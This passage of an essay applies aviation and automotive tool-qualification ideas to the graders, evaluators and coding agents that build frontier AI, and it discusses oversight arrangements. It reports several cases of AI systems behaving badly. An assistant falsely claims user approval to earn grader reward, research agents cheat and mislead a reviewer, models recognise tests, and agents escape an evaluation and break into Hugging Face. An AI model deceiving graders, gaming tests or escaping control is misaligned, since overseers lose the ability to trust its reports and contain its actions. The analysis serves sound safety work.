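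*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that applicants must define the conditions in which the model should work and use them to judge whether the data are complete and representative. If the pedestrian project's definition included wheelchair users, counting the labels before training would show that the data contained none.

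EASA sets out its objectives in a series of concept papers. The table lists some of the objectives from the first two issues, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, and the invented fault that each objective could expose.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| **DM-07 and DM-08** | Defines quality requirements for the data and verifies the data against them | The dropped labels |
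| **LM-03** | Identifies the training environment, and qualifies it if claiming credit for it | The wrong gradient |
| **LM-04** | Gives measurable bounds on how well the model generalises to new data | The unrealistic simulated images |
| **LM-06** | Documents each conversion of the model and shows that it does not degrade behaviour | The converter's coarse numbers |

LM-03 does not require every applicant to qualify a training framework. An applicant claims credit by arguing, for example, that the training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and focus on the fixed model that goes into the aircraft.

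EASA released the proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems among the additions. The announcement does not mention tools, so it is unclear whether LM-03 will change. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a post on mefby's personal blog, learning assurance remains central and the paper is not binding.

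SAE International and EUROCAE are still writing the industry's own standard, which they are developing jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their 2025 committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target date, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. By June 2026, ELISA was listing publication for the end of the year, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives 31 December 2026.

The slides describe a process built around learning assurance but give no rules for tools. The first issue will cover only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, up to DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also exclude DAL A and B at first.

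These limits postpone the hardest tool question, which is how to qualify a training framework at TQL-1. The requirements at level C are still considerable. If a level C model runs as airborne software and nobody adequately verifies the framework's output, criterion 1 of DO-178C would put the framework at TQL-3. The framework's developers probably have little reason to do the qualification work for a few aircraft makers.

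The FAA has started with individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small DAL D neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the training data, tools and settings along with the test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could show compliance.

### Is testing the finished model enough?

Guo and Validas treat the trained model as an output that a team can verify, so the framework needs no qualification if the tests are good enough. Under learning assurance, the applicant must give reasons to trust the data and the way the model learned from them, even if the model passes its tests.

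They disagree mainly over whether good test results can make up for missing evidence about training. They disagree less about qualifying the framework itself, since LM-03 makes that depend on what the applicant claims. The argument for asking for evidence about training is that tests cover only some situations, and the model's behavior in the rest isn't guaranteed. The argument against is that a well-documented training process can still produce a poor detector, which only testing would show.

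For framework faults, better testing is probably more useful than records of the training. A wrong gradient matters only through its effect on the model, and independent tests can measure that effect in every category they cover. Testing is less effective for data faults because the same omission can easily affect both the training and the test images. If one labelling tool prepares both sets, *c* in the earlier formula for shared faults is close to 1 for labels the tool drops. More test images from that tool would not help, but inspecting the data could.

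The choice also affects how much work updates require. Guo expects carmakers to release them frequently as driving conditions change and better models appear. A team that relies on testing must repeat the tests for every new model, but it can switch to a new framework version without requalifying the framework.

If the team trains 50 candidate models and picks the one with the best score on the same test images, the choice will depend partly on luck. The team therefore needs a final test on recordings that the developers have not used to choose between models.

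## What would a comparable regime require of tools that build advanced AI?

The tools that train a pedestrian detector are mostly conventional programs. OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also use their own models to help build new ones.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), "frontier" models, the most advanced of their time, already contribute to developing their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. OpenAI uses coding agents internally, which are models that edit files and run programs on their own. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models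 attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company also uses reviewer models to examine other models' reasoning and actions, and investigative agents to read the full record and decide whether a person should step in.

People still direct this work. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, as do the figures below from Anthropic's experiments.

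*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262 or of aviation's software standard. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### A hypothetical set of rules

The rules in this table are hypothetical. They adapt the two chip standards to AI-building tools, meaning any tool that trains, modifies, grades or evaluates a model.

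| Rule | Closest existing rule | What the laboratory would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventory** | Tool description in both standards | List every tool, version, setting and use |
| **Impact** | ISO 26262's TI, and DO-254's split between design and verification tools | Rate whether a fault could insert or hide an error |
| **Detection** | ISO 26262's TD | Rate the checks on each possible error, starting from TD3 |
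| **Independent assessment** | DO-254 item 3 and objective CD-10 | Verify the output by separate means and justify the coverage |
| **Qualification** | Both standards | Validate the tool for its exact use if the checks fall short of TD1 |
| **Relevant history** | Objective CD-11 | Cite comparable earlier use, but only as support if the tool can insert an error |
| **Problem reporting** | DO-254 item 6 | Record faults and trace what they affected |
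| **Requalification** | Both standards | Renew the evidence after a relevant change |

For an AI model, an inventory entry would record the exact weights, the prompt, the settings, and the files and programs the model can access. One model may need several entries, since a laboratory could use it to edit code, grade answers and evaluate the result. The inventory would then show when a tool and the check on it rely on the same model. A second copy of a model is a poor check on the first because it will probably repeat many of the same mistakes. As the shared-fault formula showed, making such a check more thorough does not help it catch the errors the two copies share.

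In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The grader belongs with the design tools because its scores determine how the weights change, so a faulty grader can insert an error. Its impact rating is easy to get wrong because it only judges answers, as a verification tool does. An evaluator that only reports on the finished model is a verification tool, though its mistakes also affect the product if engineers use its scores to choose between versions.

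An AI model can quickly build up a long history of use, but that history is hard to interpret because failures may go unnoticed. A model can complete 3,000 tasks in a day. If none of them failed, the 3/*n* bound would support a failure rate below 0.1%, but few teams could check 3,000 outputs a day for failures.

Problem reporting already happens in some form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. Existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Under the hypothetical rules, the company would also have to check which earlier models had passed the same incomplete evaluations.

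That incident also shows why requalification needs a wider trigger than in the chip standards. Evaluations that may have been adequate for earlier models were no longer adequate for the new one. A laboratory would therefore have to reassess an evaluator when the model under test changes, even if the evaluator stays the same. It could freeze an old model as its grader, much as Arm freezes a compiler, but a more capable new model might fool that grader more easily.

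The chip standards also require more evidence when the danger is greater, as rated by the ASIL or DAL. A general-purpose model has no single hazard to rate, so a laboratory would need a substitute, such as capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an OpenAI proposal that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross such a threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Assigning an ASIL takes judgement too, but an outside assessor can follow the reasoning behind it.

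### Three uses of a model

Suppose a laboratory is training an assistant to organise a company's files, and the assistant must ask permission before deleting anything. The example and its ratings are invented.

Engineers ask a coding agent to speed up the program that loads an AI assistant's 200,000 training examples. The new version is twice as fast but silently discards long examples, including 1,500 of the 2,000 that teach the assistant to ask before deleting. Training appears to run normally, and the assistant's overall scores barely change.

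This use is TI2, but it is easy to check. The edit should make the loader faster without changing its output, so a conventional program can run both versions with the same random seed and compare every batch. That would expose the missing examples immediately. If the engineers repeat the comparison after every edit, and the agent cannot alter it, they can argue for TD1.

If engineers ask the agent to improve the training method, the new code is supposed to produce a different model, so there is no old output to compare it with. Engineers can review the edit and test individual calculations, but for the rest they depend on tests of the trained assistant, which might justify TD2. The agent would then need qualification for this use but not for the other use.

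Next, a language model grades each of the assistant's attempts by reading the final message. The grader gives full marks whenever the assistant claims there that the user approved a deletion, even if the user didn't. At first the assistant makes this false claim in one attempt in 1,000, so a reviewer who reads 300 graded attempts will probably see none. But because the false claims earn high scores, training can make them more common. If each round multiplies their odds by 1.1, they will appear in half of all attempts after about 73 rounds.

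A grader's error rate before training does not reliably predict its error rate later, because training moves the assistant towards whatever the grader overrates. The engineers have to keep checking the grader during the run, especially on the attempts it scores highest. A conventional program could compare the file system's log with the user's recorded approvals and reject any attempt that deleted a file without approval, so the laboratory could argue for TD1 for this error. No such program can decide whether the assistant organised the files sensibly, so for that judgement the laboratory would have to compare the grader's scores with people's.

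OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In tool qualification terms, this keeps the reasoning available as a separate check. If graders also scored the reasoning, training could remove signs of cheating from it without removing the cheating.

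Finally, an automated evaluator plays an office worker and checks whether the assistant deletes anything without permission. Engineers could validate the evaluator by training several faulty assistants, each of which deletes without asking in a different situation, and counting how many it catches. Engineers can test an equivalence checker in the same way, by giving it a netlist with a deliberate error.

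In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring on this fault by replaying the recorded activity. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is a sensible test, but one success is weak evidence. A monitor that caught only 5% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching this one, and OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this same incident. A separate escape in September is better evidence because it was new, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

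| Use | What a fault could do | Best check | Rating with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent speeds up the data loader** | Insert an error | Exact comparison of old and new output | TD1 |
| **Agent changes the training method** | Insert an error | Code review and tests of the trained assistant | TD2 |
| **Grader checks for permission** | Insert an error | Conventional program that reads the log | TD1 |
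| **Grader judges quality** | Insert an error | People's scores for a sample of attempts | TD2 |
| **Evaluator tests the finished assistant** | Hide an error | Limited, monitored use before release | TD2 |

Without these checks, every row would be at TD3.

### A real case: automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. These behaviours included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

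Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

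(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rose from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

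The best-scoring method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Selected methods improved results on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison run with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not then refine it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

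A laboratory would rate detection by listing the possible errors in a method and finding the check for each. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Possible error | Check in the study | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **The method works only on the benchmarks the agent was optimising** | Hidden benchmark, which the operating system kept out of the agents' reach, and Petri | TD1 |
| **The score was lucky** | Hidden benchmark, Petri and tests on a larger model | TD1 |
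| **The method uses forbidden data** | A monitor that reads the code before it runs | TD2 |
| **The method damages another ability** | Tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | TD2 for large losses in those areas, TD3 elsewhere |
| **The model has a fault that nobody has a test for** | None | TD3 |

The code monitor gets only TD2 because it runs on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Cost explains why a model reviewed the code instead of people. An agent costs about $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so an hour of human review for each of the 1,601 methods would have cost about $240,000.

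The test for damaged abilities is also coarse. It rejects a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lies entirely below the base model's interval. On a hypothetical 500-question benchmark, a model could fall from 60% to 52% and still pass because the intervals would overlap.

Under ISO 26262, the rating depends on the error that is least likely to be prevented or detected. If a laboratory used the agents to make a model safe for release, the rating would be TD3. If it used them only to find methods that reduce a measured behaviour, and people then tested the chosen method for side effects, the last two errors would matter less and TD2 would be defensible. Chen and colleagues interpret their own results in a similar way, suggesting that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

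*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's website, calls the benchmark an "objective" judge of whether a fix works. The paper's term for the evaluations, "pre-specified", is more accurate because language models grade some of them.

The experiment with the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 deserves a lower rating than the main study. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best brought the model's Petri score to 65%. The released version scores 72%. Claude Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% cannot serve as independent confirmation, whereas in the main study Petri was a separate test that no agent had optimised against. The experiment should be rated TD3 until somebody confirms the result with a different kind of test.

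### No full specification of good behaviour

Nobody can write the equivalent of an HDL text for a model that will talk to millions of people about anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research depends on tasks with no clear standard of success, which people are bad at supervising. The research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even if no model tries to sabotage the work, this could leave the laboratory confident in a model it had failed to align.

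A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by narrowing each use. Conventional software can check a requirement such as "ask before deleting a file", and a laboratory can compare the output of two data loaders without a theory of good behaviour. The automated researchers also worked on failures that already had benchmarks.

A model can meet a thousand narrow requirements and still do harm in a situation that none of them covers. OpenAI concluded from the incidents with its long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Chip requirements also have gaps, as when the steering requirement left out whether the motor may restart. But an engineer can list most of the situations a steering controller will meet. The rules could therefore support qualifying a tool that checks for permission, but not one whose stated use is to make a model aligned.

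### Graders that share faults with the models they grade

A laboratory's grader and the model it grades are often trained on similar data with similar methods. Both might classify moving a file to a folder that is emptied overnight as tidying rather than deletion. The model would then move the file without asking, and the grader would approve.

Checks by conventional software help most here, because a program that reads the file system's log does not depend on what a language model classifies as a deletion. A grader from another company may also help, but less reliably.

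The laboratory can also estimate how many faults the two models share. Suppose the grader misses 10% of violations that people wrote by hand, but 40% of those that people found in the assistant's own work. If *c* is the share of the assistant's violations that the grader misses for a common reason, and it misses 10% of the rest, then:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1 = 0.4

This gives *c* as one third. The estimate assumes the two sets of violations are otherwise equally hard to spot, and that the reviewers do not share the same blind spot. Even a rough figure would be better than assuming *c* is zero.

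### Tools that exploit the check

ISO 26262 and DO-254 treat a tool error as an unintended malfunction. The missing-bit fault affects the same 41 sensor gaps no matter which gaps the tester chooses to test, so adding tests reliably improves the odds of finding it. An AI model, however, may behave differently when it recognises a test, or look for a way to pass without doing the task.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan; some cases fell into more than one group. Only the resubmissions ever worked, and none of the methods the study reports as its best came from cheating. These are only the cases the monitor caught. If it caught half, the true share would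 be nearly 5%. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Cheating can also make measurements of a model's ability unreliable. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating had this effect on its estimate of the length of tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Counting the cheated tasks as successes could overstate a model's ability, and counting them as failures could understate it.

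A clean test record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise tests. A model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks has a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure if it cannot recognise them. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, its chance rises to 74%.

Some defences do not depend on the model's honesty. A laboratory can keep test data where the agent has no access, as Chen and colleagues did, and use ordinary permissions to stop the agent editing the scoring program. OpenAI's guidelines include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with limits on this that would block a run if exceeded. They also include storing records so that nobody can alter them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to escape from its training systems.

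These defences come from computer security more than from tool qualification. Security testers assume an opponent who will look for the weakest check, and an AI-building tool with access to its own tests calls for the same assumption. The detection rating would then depend on how well a check works against a model instructed to defeat it. A strong result would justify more confidence than many ordinary tests, though only against opponents of about the same ability.

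### How do safety cases for training compare?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and expected that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

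OpenAI turned to the idea after the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

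Several of the September guidelines resemble the hypothetical rules. Under these guidelines, developers would review the training data, adjust graders to penalise cheating, keep tamper-proof records, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but a tool inventory would also include the programs and models a laboratory uses in earlier training and in pre-release evaluations.

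A safety case is an argument that a training run or a model is safe, while a tool rating shows how far to trust one piece of the evidence. If the safety case for the file assistant cites 10,000 automated trials with no unauthorised deletion, a reader cannot judge that evidence without knowing whether the evaluator would have detected one. The guidelines also suggest using AI agents to clean training data, alongside manual review. Such an agent could discard the examples about asking permission, just as the faulty data loader did, so it needs its own rating.

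Barrett and colleagues studied a small part of a safety case, the claim that a model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The claim has seven components, all of which must hold, so 95% confidence in it requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95). A complete safety case would have many more components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such figures where the evidence depends on judgements about the future.

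Several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each leave a 10% doubt, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both rely on the same faulty grader, the doubt could remain close to 10%. An inventory of the tools each argument relies on would reveal this shared dependence.

Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models instead of human experts to estimate some of the probabilities, because the process would be easier to repeat, though it could still repeat the same errors. Under the hypothetical rules, those models would count as verification tools and need a rating like any other.

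### Who would be the assessor?

OpenAI's current arrangement is closer to the car industry's than to aviation's, since carmakers may use their own employees as assessors. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a prospective evaluator, proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or refute them and report publicly. Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

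Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would subvert the people who control it. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is effectively a detection rating. The second and third also depend on checking tools, since a weak evaluator or monitor would make both look true.

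On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their scope:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader study of the monitors awaits agreement |
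| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's task is the closest to assessing a tool, because it requires of an evaluation roughly what objective CD-10 requires of a netlist check. Six weeks is a short time for this task, and the results will go out of date when the models change.

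The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though such checks are a large part of an aviation authority representative's job. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their view on access.

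OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Buyers of a certified chip tool often get less disclosure than this.

Standards and enforcement are further behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It could write rules with the industry, as RTCA does in aviation, but regulators back RTCA's rules. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September.

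Existing law goes somewhat further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles severe risks under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Its processes apply to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. Because the scope is defined by model, a laboratory could comply without rating each use of a model as a grader or a coding agent.

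In aviation, the FAA's designated representatives work closely enough with a project to see its records, but they judge it on the agency's behalf. A government could similarly authorise embedded evaluators who report to an agency with the power to stop a training run. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds does not settle how to enforce them or what role governments might have.
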